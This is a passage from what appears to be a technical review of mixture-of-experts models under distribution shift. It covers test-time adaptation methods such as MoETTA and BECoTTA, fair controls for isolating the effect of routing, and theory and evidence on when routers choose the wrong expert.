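| DomainNet | Artistic style | 41.2 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| SVIRO | Car model (interior views) | 85.7 | 89.6 | 90.3 |
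| Camelyon | Hospital (tissue images) | 93.1 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| FMOW | World region (satellite images) | 40.6 | 44.8 | 46.6 |

GMoE beat the plain transformer on all eight datasets, by 2.2 points on average. The largest gain was on TerraIncognita, where the plain transformer was unusually weak and GMoE ended up only 1.3 points ahead of the ResNet-50. GMoE uses 4% more computation per picture than the plain transformer, but it has 33.8 million parameters rather than 21.7 million, so some of the gain may come from its larger size.

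The experts' effect on accuracy depended on where they were placed. When Li and colleagues put expert layers in every second block instead of in only two late blocks, accuracy was 1 to 10 points below the plain transformer's on all five datasets they tried. They argue that parts such as trunks only become recognisable in the later blocks.

Changes to training helped about as much as the experts did. On the first five datasets, the plain transformer averaged 65.5% and GMoE 67.9%. SWAD, a method that averages a network's weights over many training steps, raised the plain transformer to 67.4%. GMoE with SWAD reached 68.5%, so the experts' advantage shrank by more than half, to 1.1 points. A more elaborate pretraining recipe for ResNet-50 raised its TerraIncognita score to 49.9%, above GMoE's.

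A harder experiment casts doubt on whether the experts help with distribution shift in particular. Li and colleagues trained each model on one of DomainNet's six domains and tested it on the other five, taking each domain in turn. Averaged over the 30 pairs of training and test domains, GMoE was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the plain transformer, compared with 0.7 points on new pictures from the training domain. Li and colleagues emphasise relative gains, which are larger on the unseen domains because accuracy there is so low. In percentage points, GMoE looks like a slightly better classifier on both seen and unseen domains. Accuracy also remained very low on some unseen domains. After training on paintings alone, GMoE recognised 5.3% of quick line drawings and the plain transformer 5.0%.

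### Adapting during use

GMoE's experts are fixed once training ends. Test-time adaptation instead updates some of a model's parameters using the unlabelled images it receives after deployment, so in principle the model can adjust to conditions that were absent from its training data.

Without labels, the model needs some other signal to learn from. Many methods use the entropy of its own predictions, which measures how undecided they are:

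$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class *c*. The entropy is 0.67 if the model gives "truck" 0.6 and "bus" 0.4, and 0.33 if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The method changes the parameters a little to lower the entropy, then moves on to the next batch. This can improve accuracy because the more confident predictions are usually right, and a change that makes them more confident may also help with harder pictures in the same conditions.

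An early method called Tent updates only the normalisation layers. Each of these layers rescales its input to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each feature by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. These scales and offsets are a tiny share of the model, about 40,000 numbers out of 86 million in the transformer that Fan and colleagues used to test MoETTA.

Tent applies the same changes to the model for every picture. That may be enough if all the pictures are foggy, but Fan and colleagues considered a server that handles requests from many devices, where one batch may hold a foggy picture, a noisy one and a sketch. They used Tent to adapt a model separately to each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and compared the resulting parameter changes. The average cosine similarity between two corruptions' changes was 0.69, where 0 would mean unrelated directions. The changes for fog,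 as identified from the paper's numbering, had nearly zero similarity to those for some other corruptions. Yin and colleagues' work on frequencies suggests that fog would differ from the rest.

With an average similarity of 0.69, the 15 changes still have much in common. If they were equally large, a typical change would have a similarity of about 0.84 to their average, so a shared update should help most corruptions but do much less for fog. Fan and colleagues also prove that the expected similarity approaches 0.5 in a model with many parameters, and conclude that disagreement is inevitable. But their proof treats the pretrained parameters and the two adapted versions as independent random draws. Real adaptation starts from the pretrained parameters and usually stays near them, so the measured 0.69 is better evidence than the proof.

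Other results confirm that mixing conditions makes adaptation harder. MGTTA, which uses a second network to turn gradients into better updates, had a published accuracy of 71.3% with one corruption at a time and 65.9% with all corruptions mixed. *TestMate* (2026) tested adaptation on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, using images from three datasets. Tent and two other methods did better than the unadapted model when the datasets came one after another, but worse than it when the datasets were shuffled together.

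### How MoETTA works

MoETTA gives each normalisation layer several sets of changes instead of one. Each set is an expert, and all of them start at zero, so the model begins exactly as it was after pretraining. For each batch of 64 pictures, the system goes through these steps:

1. At each routed layer, the router picks one expert for the whole picture, and the layer adds that expert's settings to the frozen pretrained ones.
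2. The model makes its predictions, which count as its answers, and computes their entropy.
3. It drops every picture whose entropy is above the running average from the entropy loss. It gives the most confident of the remaining pictures the most weight.
4. It updates the routers and the chosen experts to lower the weighted entropy, with a load-balancing penalty to keep several experts in use.

If foggy pictures go to one expert and noisy ones to another, their updates no longer interfere. The router receives no labels for conditions such as fog, so it has to learn a useful division from the entropy alone, starting from random weights.

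Fan and colleagues tested this on three shuffled streams. The first contains the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. The second, called potpourri, adds ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. The third, potpourri+, also adds clean ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer. EATA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain and redundant pictures.

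| Stream | Not adapted | Tent | EATA | MGTTA | MoETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 55.5 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| Potpourri | 54.2 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| Potpourri+ | 55.9 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.4 | 66.2 |

MoETTA ranked first on every stream and, unlike MGTTA, needed no extra images for its preparation. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, it also beat every other method tested by 2.7 to 3.0 points. It took about 2.5 times as long as running the model without adaptation, compared with 2.3 times for Tent.

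Most of the improvement on ViT-B/16 comes from adaptation itself. On ImageNet-C, Tent gains 7.7 points with a single set of changes, while MoETTA gains 11.7. MoETTA leads MGTTA by 1.0 point on ImageNet-C and 2.1 points on potpourri. The larger lead may partly reflect tuning. Fan and colleagues chose the rivals' learning rates on the ImageNet-C stream, but they changed MoETTA's number of experts and balancing penalty for wider streams such as potpourri.

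Potpourri also draws most of its images from one source, ImageNet-C, which supplies 750,000 of roughly 838,000, or 89%. The rest are sketches, renditions and difficult photographs, and the published averages do not show how much MoETTA improved on them.

### Reading the ablations

Fan and colleagues removed one component at a time to see what each contributes. The figures below are average accuracy over the three streams. The unadapted model averages 55.2%.

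| Version of MoETTA | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 66.2 |
| Router learns only from load balancing | 64.0 |
| No filtering of uncertain pictures | 62.9 |
| No extra weight for confident pictures | 61.7 |
| One expert for each whole batch | 27.4 |
| No expert module | 22.4 |
| No load balancing | 21.3 |
| Same expert choice in every layer | 19.9 |

Removing the expert module lowers the score by 44 points, to 22.4%, but this gap probably overstates the experts' contribution. Without the module, the method should resemble EATA, which averages 63.2% on these streams. Instead it scores far below the unadapted model, which suggests that the update process broke down.

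The likely cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At MoETTA's rate of 0.001, Tent's accuracy on the ImageNet-C stream was 53.6%, compared with 63.1% at half that rate. Other methods were even more sensitive. The accuracy of DeYO, a relative of EATA, fell from 63.9% to 34.1% when the rate rose tenfold. Fan and colleagues searched for a good rate for every rival method, but they do not mention doing so for the ablated versions.

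Removing the experts also makes each training step larger. If nine experts are used equally, each learns from about a ninth of the pictures in a batch, while the loss is averaged over all the pictures that pass the filter. A single shared set of changes learns from all of those pictures, so at the same learning rate its steps could be up to nine times as large. Steps also grow if the router sends a whole batch to one expert, or if it collapses onto one expert because nothing balances the load. Larger steps would explain three of the four failures without any reference to specialisation, but they don't obviously explain the fourth, in which every layer has to use the same choice of expert.

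Comparing MoETTA with well-tuned rivals gives a better estimate of the experts' value. MoETTA averages 3.0 points more than EATA and 1.7 more than MGTTA. When the router learns only from load balancing, nothing in its training encourages it to group similar pictures, yet the system keeps 8.8 of the complete version's 11.0-point gain over the unadapted model. Learning where to send each picture therefore adds about 2.2 points.

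It is unclear what the experts specialise in. Fan and colleagues show that the experts' parameters diverge during adaptation, most of all in the early layers, which they suggest may handle the textures that corruptions affect. But they do not report which corruptions go to which expert. Accuracy also improved when they froze the first few normalisation layers and put experts only in the later ones. If the main benefit came from treating blur and noise separately, we would expect the early layers to matter most, as they did in Dodge and Karam's experiments.

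### Conditions that come one after another

A single car is more likely to drive through fog, then at night, and then through fog again a week later than to meet fifteen corruptions in shuffled order. Researchers call this setting continual test-time adaptation. Its main danger is forgetting, because a model that keeps adjusting to the night may lose what it learned about fog.

Lee, Yoon and Hwang (2024) designed experts for this setting in *BECoTTA*. Each expert is a small low-rank module added to a frozen transformer, and a router activates a few of them for each input. Only the active experts change, so adapting to night scenes should leave the experts used for fog mostly intact. Lee and colleagues tested the method on segmentation of real driving scenes in clear, foggy, night, snowy and overcast conditions, and repeated the whole sequence ten times. Scores are percentages for mean intersection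 over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

| Method | Parameters updated (millions) | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Tent | 0.02 | 47.9 | 34.6 |
| EcoTTA | 3.46 | 51.3 | 48.2 |
| CoTTA | 54.72 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| BECoTTA, small | 0.09 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| BECoTTA, large | 3.16 | 51.3 | 51.3 |

Tent ended up performing far worse than the model it started from. BECoTTA's performance did not decline. Its small version slightly outperformed CoTTA, which updates the whole network, and changed about 600 times fewer parameters.

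However, BECoTTA's scores barely rose either. Lee and colleagues trained its experts for ten passes through labelled driving data before use, then lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its earlier value during use. Much of the gain over the unadapted model may therefore come from the earlier training. But they report that BECoTTA also beat Tent and CoTTA when its experts started from random values.

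A stronger version, BECoTTA+, gives up part of the third approach. Lee and colleagues first altered the training pictures to create named conditions such as bright, dark and blurred, then trained a classifier to recognise them and gave each condition its own router. The conditions did not have to match those met in use. With only ordinary and brightened pictures in this preparation, the score on night scenes still rose from 35.1% to 38.1%. BECoTTA+ reached 54.2% overall. But the driving model without experts or adaptation reached 52.9% after training on the same altered pictures, more than BECoTTA achieved without them. CoTTA, given the same preparation, reached 54.9%. In this test, varied training data helped more than experts did, as one would expect from the case for a generalist.

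BECoTTA also did poorly when Fan and colleagues ran it on their shuffled streams, without the named conditions. It scored 61.6% on ImageNet-C with ViT-B/16, below Tent's 63.2%. On potpourri with ConvNeXt, it averaged 28.3%, and the standard deviation between runs was 20.5 points. Lee and colleagues did not design it for such streams, but the result shows that adding experts does not by itself make adaptation stable.

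Newer systems vary the design. *Decomposing the Neurons* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of only 0.2 points over the best earlier method in a five-round segmentation test. Its successor, *MoASE++* (2026), uses soft routing and learns from a "teacher", a slowly changing average of the model's past versions. *IMSE* (Baek and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into fixed components, treats each component as an expert and adapts only its strength. When the system recognises a condition it has met before, it retrieves the strengths it learned then. This improved accuracy by 3.4 points in continual adaptation, with 385 times fewer trainable parameters.

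Methods without experts can also handle mixed streams. *MixTTA* (2026), which mixes information between a model's feature channels and has no router, reports gains when all 15 corruptions appear in the same batch.

### Learning from wrong predictions

Any method that minimises entropy can make a model more certain of a wrong answer. If a foggy picture shows a bus and the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.6, lowering the entropy raises that probability. If many foggy buses follow, each update makes the next mistake more likely. In the extreme case, a model can reach zero entropy by giving every picture the same label with full confidence. When Fan and colleagues moved to a larger transformer, EATA's accuracy on potpourri+ fell to 1.4%, which is consistent with this kind of collapse.

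The damage may take time to appear. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) found that methods based on entropy did well on the first few conditions in a sequence and much worse on later ones. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues raised CoTTA's learning rate, accuracy rose at first, then fell as the model forgot. An unsafe setting could therefore look like an improvement in a short trial.

If foggy pictures go to their own expert, the mistakes it learns from them don't affect the other experts. But routing can also make such mistakes worse. MoETTA's router is trained on the same entropy loss as its experts, so it tends to favour experts that make the model more confident, whether or not they make it more accurate. An expert that confidently labels every picture a truck could receive more of them, and only the load-balancing penalty would counteract this.

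Filtering out uncertain pictures helps, but it cannot catch confident mistakes. Another safeguard is to let less of the model change. *Mixture of Prototypes for Test-time Adaptive Segmentation* freezes its experts and adapts only the router, which it trains to make confident predictions while spreading its choices over many experts. Baek and colleagues found that minimising entropy often makes a model's features less varied, so the model relies on signs of the condition rather than on the object. Their system adds a loss that rewards varied responses.

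## Does the gain come from routing or from size and averaging?

A system of experts that beats a single network usually has more parameters, and it also averages several outputs unless it uses top-1 routing. Either difference can raise accuracy even if the router chooses badly. For example, Hampshire and Waibel's routed speech system had both advantages over the single network it beat.

### What averaging and size do by themselves

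Averaging helps more when the networks' predictions differ more. Suppose a picture shows a bus. One network gives "bus" a probability of 0.9 and "truck" 0.1, and another gives each 0.5. The Brier score adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, so lower is better. It is 0.02 for the first network and 0.50 for the second, or 0.26 on average. Averaging the two networks' probabilities gives "bus" 0.7 and "truck" 0.3, which scores 0.18. The improvement of 0.08 equals the variance of the two networks' predictions, summed over the classes.

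Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that averaged groups of four networks did better under shift than their individual members, but only by as much as their better performance on ordinary pictures predicted. In the terms of Taori and colleagues, the groups' effective robustness was about zero, even though networks that differ only in their random starting values disagree more on shifted pictures than on ordinary ones. A single wider network also matched a group of four ResNet-18s on both CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of its test set.

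Averaging several models still helps when each one already uses routing. *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) averaged the predictions of several complete V-MoEs, and this improved them about as much as it improved ordinary vision transformers. Four V-MoEs with 8 experts per layer also made better predictions on ImageNet than one V-MoE with 32, although they needed more computation. When a system uses both routing and averaging, its overall score therefore does not measure how much each contributed.

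### What a fair test needs

To credit a gain to routing, an experiment has to rule out the other explanations. The main controls are:

- Equal total parameters: a single network as large as all the experts together shows whether size alone would produce the gain.
- Equal compute: a single network that does as much computation per picture shows whether the extra processing would.
- Equal training data, training recipe and image resolution: any of these can change robustness without a router.
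- A plain average of the same experts: if it does as well as the router's weighting, the router adds nothing.
- Random or swapped routing: this keeps the size and computation and removes only the match between inputs and experts.

No single network can match a sparse system on both parameters and compute, because a sparse system stores experts that it does not use for every input. A thorough test therefore needs two single networks, one matched on parameters and the other on compute. Another option is to match accuracy. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) compares V-MoE under attack with a vision transformer enlarged until it was about as accurate on ordinary pictures. The enlarged transformer needed 17.9 billion operations per picture, while V-MoE needed 12.4 billion.

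*Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of routing in language models, recommends comparing routers using the same trained experts. If each method trains its own, a higher score may come from better experts rather than better routing. The study also includes an oracle, which uses the correct answers to choose experts. This isn't possible in practice, but it shows how much a better router could gain.

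### A theoretical advantage at equal size

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why routing could help even at equal total size. It assumes that features come in blocks and that each input carries a signal in only one block, while noise affects every feature. As a rough example, if some features respond only to animals and others only to vehicles, a picture of a bus produces no signal in the animal features, but noise in them can still disturb the answer. Each expert receives only one block, so it avoids the noise in the others, whereas a dense model (a single model without routing) receives the noise from every block.

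The simplest case has two features, each of which carries the signal for half of the inputs. The correct output is the true value of the active feature. This value has a variance of 1, and so does the noise on each feature. An expert multiplies its one feature by a weight *w*, and its expected squared error, called the risk, is

$$R_{expert} = (1-w)^2 + w^2$$

The first term is the signal that the expert loses and the second is the noise that it lets through. The best weight is 1/2, which gives a risk of 0.50. The dense model weights both features and adds the results, so it lets through twice as much noise:

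$$R_{dense} = (1-w)^2 + 2w^2$$

The dense model's best weight is 1/3, which gives a risk of 0.67. Both systems have two parameters, one per feature, but the dense model must lower its weights to limit the noise, which loses more of the signal.

The general result has the same form. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that use block *i*, $\Sigma_i$ the covariance of its features without noise, $\beta_i$ the true coefficients and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The two risks are

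$$R_{experts} = \sum_i p_i \sigma^2 \beta_i^{T} \Sigma_i (\Sigma_i + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \beta_i$$

$$R_{dense} = \sum_i p_i \sigma^2 \beta_i^{T} \Sigma_i (p_i \Sigma_i + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \beta_i$$

The two risks differ only in the extra $p_i$ inside the dense model's brackets. Since $p_i$ is at most 1, the dense model's risk is never lower than the experts'. The gap grows with the number of blocks. With ten features instead of two, the dense model's risk rises to 0.91, close to the 1.00 of a model that always answers zero, while the experts' risk stays at 0.50.

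These formulas assume the same noise in training and use. Sun and colleagues also analyse noise that becomes stronger after training, which is closer to distribution shift. The result then depends on the strength of the signal. In the two-feature case, the weights stay at 1/2 and 1/3. If the noise in use has variance *t*, the risk is 0.25 + 0.25*t* for the experts and 0.44 + 0.22*t* for the dense model. The experts' lead shrinks as the noise grows and disappears at *t* = 7, although both systems are by then worse than always answering zero. If the signal has a variance of 5 instead of 1, the experts' lead grows with the noise. Sun and colleagues give one example of a condition that favours experts, a signal more than four times as strong as the training noise.

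The theorems assume a linear model, inputs that each use exactly one block, and a router that always picks the right block. The one-block assumption seems the least worrying. When Sun and colleagues added a disturbance that spread across all the blocks, experts with correct routing still beat a dense classifier by 9 to 10 percentage points.

Perfect routing is a much stronger assumption. Sun and colleagues argue that a simple router can be nearly perfect, but they prove only that it comes close to the best possible router if it has enough training data. In the two-feature case, the best possible router picks the feature with the larger absolute value and is right only about 61% of the time. The experts' risk is then about 0.72, worse than the dense model's 0.67. Larger blocks make routing easier. With 100 features per block and the same signal and noise, picking the block with more total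 energy would be right more than 99% of the time. The theory therefore supports routing well when the signal is strong or spread over many features, but poorly when the router has little information to use.

Sun and colleagues also used experts with a learned router to build small classifiers that read a language model's internal features. On three of four text datasets, heavy noise lowered the experts' scores less than the single classifiers' scores. On the fourth, a set of news articles, the experts lost 7.8% and the best single classifier lost 3.9%.

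### V-MoE against a larger transformer

Sun and colleagues tested the idea by comparing V-MoE-B/16 with ViT-L/16, a larger vision transformer without experts, on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Pictures | ViT-L/16 | V-MoE-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.3 | 84.8 |
| Noise, severity 1 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Noise, severity 3 | 74.2 | 77.9 |
| Noise, severity 5 | 46.6 | 59.7 |

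The two models are almost equally accurate on clean pictures, but V-MoE leads by 13.1 points under the heaviest noise. Sun and colleagues attribute this to routing, since V-MoE activates only 37% as many parameters.

But the comparison does not isolate the effect of routing. V-MoE received pictures 384 pixels wide, while ViT-L received pictures only 224 pixels wide. Both models cut pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so V-MoE processed 576 patches per picture and ViT-L processed 196. Multiplying patches by active parameters suggests that V-MoE did about 9% more computation, even before counting its attention layers. The higher resolution may also reduce the effect of noise, because an object covers nearly three times as many pixels and, if the noise in each pixel is independent, more of it averages out. The models also differ in total parameters, which are equal in the theorems.

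The models also had different training recipes, and training can change robustness to noise by much more than 13 points, as Rusak and colleagues showed by fine-tuning on Gaussian noise.

Videau, Leite and colleagues (2024) provide a better-matched comparison in *Mixture of Experts for Image Classification*, where they trained image models with and without experts using similar settings. They pre-trained the transformers below on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The models with experts have eight of them in every second block and use top-2 routing. Accuracy is in per cent.

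| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 | 82.6 | 38.9 | 50.8 | 39.0 |
| ViT-S with experts | 72 | 83.0 | 35.3 | 51.0 | 39.4 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 85.2 | 56.0 | 61.5 | 46.9 |
| ViT-B with experts | 285 | 85.2 | 48.1 | 59.3 | 45.9 |

ViT-B with experts had more than three times as many parameters as plain ViT-B and did 50% more computation, but it was no more accurate on ordinary pictures and did worse on all three shifted sets. Videau and colleagues conclude that experts help under domain change only where they already improve ordinary accuracy, which happened mostly in smaller models. Even this may overstate the benefit, since ViT-S with experts was better on ImageNet but worse on ImageNet-A. These sets contain no added noise, so the results don't contradict the noise-filter theory, but they show that an expert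 model with the same clean accuracy as a plain model isn't necessarily more robust.

In the same study, whether experts helped depended on the training recipe. With an older recipe and training on ImageNet alone, ViT-B was 0.4 points more accurate with experts than without, but with a better recipe it was 0.3 points less accurate.

The type of router also affected accuracy under distribution shift. On a ViT-S trained only on ImageNet, replacing a plain linear router with one that compares directions, as GMoE's does, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 20.3% to 15.9%.

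### Changing only how the experts combine

Another way to isolate the effect of routing is to keep the number and size of the experts fixed and change how the system combines them. *DARA* (Xie and Xu, 2026) does this for animal re-identification, which means matching a new photograph of an animal to earlier photographs of the same individual. It freezes a small image network and adds three low-rank experts at each of two stages. Each expert computes a correction to the network's features. The router picks two experts based on nine image statistics, such as sharpness and contrast, and some of the network's features. It is trained without corruption labels.

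In the test, each new photograph had one of eight ImageNet-C corruptions at a random severity, and the earlier photographs were clean. The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when correct matches rank nearer the top of the list.

| Dataset | New photographs | One expert | Plain average of three | Learned top-2 of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers | 424 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Cattle | 85 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 85.1 |
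| Dogs | 104 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 56.9 |
| Sea stars | 189 | 34.8 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Mean | | 51.8 | 53.2 | 55.7 |

Averaging three experts instead of using one added 1.3 points, and learned routing added another 2.5. The plain average has as many experts as the routed version, so size cannot explain the 2.5-point gain. The router's weights also differed between noise, blur and other corruptions, as expected if it matches experts to conditions. However, the largest gains came on the two datasets with the fewest new photographs. Xie and Xu repeated the random corruptions ten times, but each repeat tested the same animals.

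Most of DARA's improvement came from training on corrupted pictures. Before this training, the network averaged 30.2. A single expert, with no routing, raised this to 51.8.

*FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) reports a wider set of checks on a system for recognising low-resolution faces. The system replaces the small network in each transformer block with three experts and a top-2 router, which roughly doubles the model's capacity and raises its computation by 66%. The scores below show how often the system's best match was the right person on TinyFace, a dataset of low-resolution faces.

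| Version | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 76.18 |
| One expert removed after training | 75.05–75.10 |
| Two experts removed after training | 68.56–69.98 |
| Experts switched after training | 69.68 |
| No experts | 75.10 |
| Random choice of experts | 75.40 |
| Learned router without its auxiliary losses | 74.94 |

Narayan and Patel argue that the large drops after removing two experts or switching them show that the gain comes from specialisation rather than extra capacity. But removing two experts leaves one ordinary network in each block, and the version that never had experts scored 75.10 with the same arrangement. The drops therefore show that the trained system depends on having its experts in the right places, but not how much it gained from having experts.

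Random choice is a fairer control. It scored so far above the switched version that the network was almost certainly trained with random choices, which let its other layers adjust to them. Choosing experts at random added 0.30 points over having no experts, and learned routing added another 0.78, which is a small margin. Changing the weight of the auxiliary losses, which balance the load and keep the router's scores small, moved the complete system's result between 76.09% and 76.48%. Without those losses, learned routing did worse than random choice.

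The choice of baseline matters even more. In Narayan and Patel's main comparison, FaceMoE scored 4.9 points higher than an ordinary fine-tuned transformer of the same type, which scored 71.32%. Its lead over their own version without experts was 1.1 points.

Tests in other fields show gains of a similar size. In *VR-JEPA* (2026), a system for reasoning about video, learned routing scored 46.1% on unfamiliar material, compared with 44.7% for equal weights and 44.8% for random ones. Its leads over them on familiar material were similar, at 2.0 and 1.1 points respectively, so routing did not help with shift in particular. *UniPool* (2026) reports that randomising the router in one deep layer at a time lowered the average accuracy of three large language models by 1.0 to 1.6 points. This probably understates the total value of routing, because every other layer kept its learned router.

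Judging by the controls, routing gives a modest benefit, typically one to three percentage points beyond size and averaging. In MoETTA's ablations, learning which expert to use added about 2.2 points. Dodge and Karam's gate beat a plain average of its experts by a wider margin, but those experts did poorly on distortions they didn't specialise in, so the average was a weak baseline. Their smaller version with shared late layers also beat the full mixture, which is further evidence that size does not fully explain the gain.

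The evidence does not show that a routed system beats an equally large single network trained on the same corrupted pictures. Xie and Xu come closest to testing this, because DARA adds only 0.5% to the size of its network. When they retrained the whole network on corrupted pictures without a router, it scored 63.4, well ahead of DARA's 55.7. But full retraining could change all the network's parameters, while DARA's training could change only its small experts and router. DARA's result is therefore useful mainly to an engineer who cannot retrain the original model.

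## Does the router choose well when the input is corrupted or unfamiliar?

In controlled tests, routing typically improved results by one to three percentage points, mostly on conditions like those in the training data. Whether that gain holds under a new shift depends on the router, a learned model that receives the same corrupted picture as the experts. Fog that makes a bus hard to recognise may also make it hard for the router to choose a suitable expert.

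### How often the router must be right

Top-1 routing beats a generalist only if

$$r S + (1-r) M > G$$

A router that usually picks the right expert can still be less accurate than a single generalist. On blurred pictures from Caltech101, Dodge and Karam's blur expert scored 0.71, their noise expert 0.40 and their generalist 0.68. A router that sent 80% of these pictures to the blur expert and the rest to the noise expert would score 0.65. To beat the generalist, it would have to choose the blur expert more than 90% of the time. On noisy pictures, the noise expert scored 0.79 and the generalist 0.80, so even a router that sent every picture to the noise expert would be less accurate than the generalist.

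The same calculation for all four datasets gives these minimum values of *r*:

| Dataset | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | No router suffices | 90% |
| Caltech256 | 88% | 76% |
| Scene67 | 89% | No router suffices |
| ImageNet subset | No router suffices | 89% |

Dodge and Karam published the scores but not these thresholds, which are calculated from the scores by assuming that every misrouted picture goes to the expert for the other distortion. Because the scores are given to only two decimal places, the 90% figure could be anywhere from 87% to 94%.

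Their own gate met every threshold that a router could meet, but only on the kinds of noise and blur it had trained on.

The calculation also assumes that the router's mistakes are unrelated to how difficult a picture is. The blur expert leads the generalist by 0.03 on Caltech101, so routing beats the generalist only if the misrouted share, multiplied by the average loss of accuracy on those pictures, stays below 0.03. If the misrouted pictures are typical, the loss is 0.31 and the router can misroute about 10% of pictures. If the router confuses only faintly blurred pictures, which any of the experts can handle, the loss might be 0.10 and the limit 30%. If it fails mainly on pictures that only the blur expert can recognise, the loss might be 0.60 and the limit 5%.

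Evidence from language models suggests that routers choose poorly when the model is uncertain. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze four language models and compared the experts the router chose for each token (a word or part of a word) with other sets that needed the same computation. They scored each set by the probability the model then gave to the correct next token. The router's preferences agreed well with these scores where the model was confident. On the uncertain tokens that decide difficult reasoning, its preferences were almost unrelated to the scores, although better sets of experts existed.

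Yoon and colleagues attribute this to training, where the task loss scores only the experts that ran. A top-k router for images could have the same problem. Dodge and Karam's gate avoids it because its training targets come from running all three experts on the same images and comparing the results.

Soft routing can do better than the break-even calculation suggests. On Caltech101, Dodge and Karam's full mixture tied with the generalist on noise, scoring 0.80, and beat it on blur, scoring 0.72. Overall, it beat the generalist in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other.

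Averaging also limits how much an uninformative router hurts performance. If the router gave each expert equal weight, the system would score 0.66 on blurred Caltech101 pictures, whereas picking one of the three experts at random would score 0.49 on average. Averaging helps much less on blurred Scene67 pictures, where the two scores are 0.23 and 0.22. The clean and noise experts are so poor there that their predictions mostly make the combined result worse.

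Dodge and Karam also tried dropping the router and taking the class with the highest probability from any expert. Averaged over noise and blur, this did worse than the router's hard choice on every dataset, by 0.02 on Caltech101 and 0.09 on Scene67. Evidently, experts are often confident about pictures they are unsuited to.

### How corruption leads to a wrong choice

Nielsen, Abdullaev and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts*, derive a formula for how noise causes misrouting. They treat the inputs that suit each expert as a cluster of vectors, and routing as finding the cluster to which a vector belongs. In the simplest case, each cluster has the same spread *s* in every direction, the centres of two neighbouring clusters are a distance *D* apart, and the corruption adds random noise with standard deviation *n*. The probability of choosing the wrong one is then

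$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{D}{2\sqrt{s^2+n^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If *D* is 4 and *s* is 1, a router without added noise is wrong 2.3% of the time. With noise of *n* = 1 it is wrong 7.9% of the time, and with *n* = 2 it is wrong 18.6% of the time. Against the 90% threshold for blurred Caltech101 pictures, the router would pass at the first noise level and fail at the second.

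The formula applies to noise that averages to zero, which scatters the vectors without moving the cluster as a whole. Fog or a new camera might move every vector the same way. In the example, a shift of 1 towards the neighbouring cluster would make the router wrong 16% of the time even without random noise, and a shift of 3 would raise that to 84%. A router can therefore do much worse than chance on an unfamiliar condition if that condition resembles another expert's.

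Sun and colleagues analyse this kind of mistake in the linear model where each input carries its signal in one block of features. In their misrouting theorem, the input also carries a strong signal in a second block, so the router picks that block's expert. For example, a bus with a large picture of a dog on its side would activate the animal features as well as the vehicle ones. The chosen expert never receives the vehicle features, so its answer depends entirely on the distraction. A dense model is also affected by the dog, but it still receives the vehicle features.

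The theorem gives an error formula for each system, and either error can be larger. Sun and colleagues note that the dense model may do better if only these two experts are ever in use, as in the two-feature example, where the signal and the noise both have a variance of 1. If the distracting signal is twice as strong as an ordinary one, the expected squared error is 0.50 for the correct expert, 1.11 for the dense model and 2.25 for the wrong expert. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.00, so the misrouted system does far worse than one that ignores its input. Filtering protects a correctly routed expert from irrelevant features, but it also removes the evidence that would correct a wrong choice.

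Nielsen and colleagues propose a router that separates the clusters better. It measures how much each feature varies among patches sent to the same expert in the previous layer, then divides the feature by that spread before scoring the next layer's experts. If those patches have similar colours but vary widely in brightness, the router gives colour more weight and brightness less. The method adds no learned parameters and changes speed and memory use by about 1% or less.

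The new router provably lowers the probability of misrouting if the clusters are well separated on the features that vary least within them. The practical gains under natural and stylistic shift are tiny. On a 280-million-parameter image transformer with 16 experts and top-2 routing, accuracy rose from 9.38% to 9.42% on ImageNet-A and from 32.07% to 32.35% on ImageNet-R. It also rose from 76.10% to 76.31% on ordinary ImageNet, so there is no sign that the router helps with shift in particular. However, these datasets contain no added noise, so a test on ImageNet-C, which does, would be closer to the theory.

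### A speech router that stopped choosing

A router can also give up distinguishing conditions before it ever meets an unfamiliar one. Coppieters de Gibson, Garner and Honnet (2024), in *An investigation of modularity for noise robustness in conformer-based ASR*, studied recognition of read newspaper sentences, either clean or with the noise of buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas. They replaced the first block of a standard speech network with two, three or five copies, each an expert for one condition:

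- two experts: clean and noisy speech
- three experts: clean speech, real noise and noise added artificially
- five experts: clean speech and each of the four places

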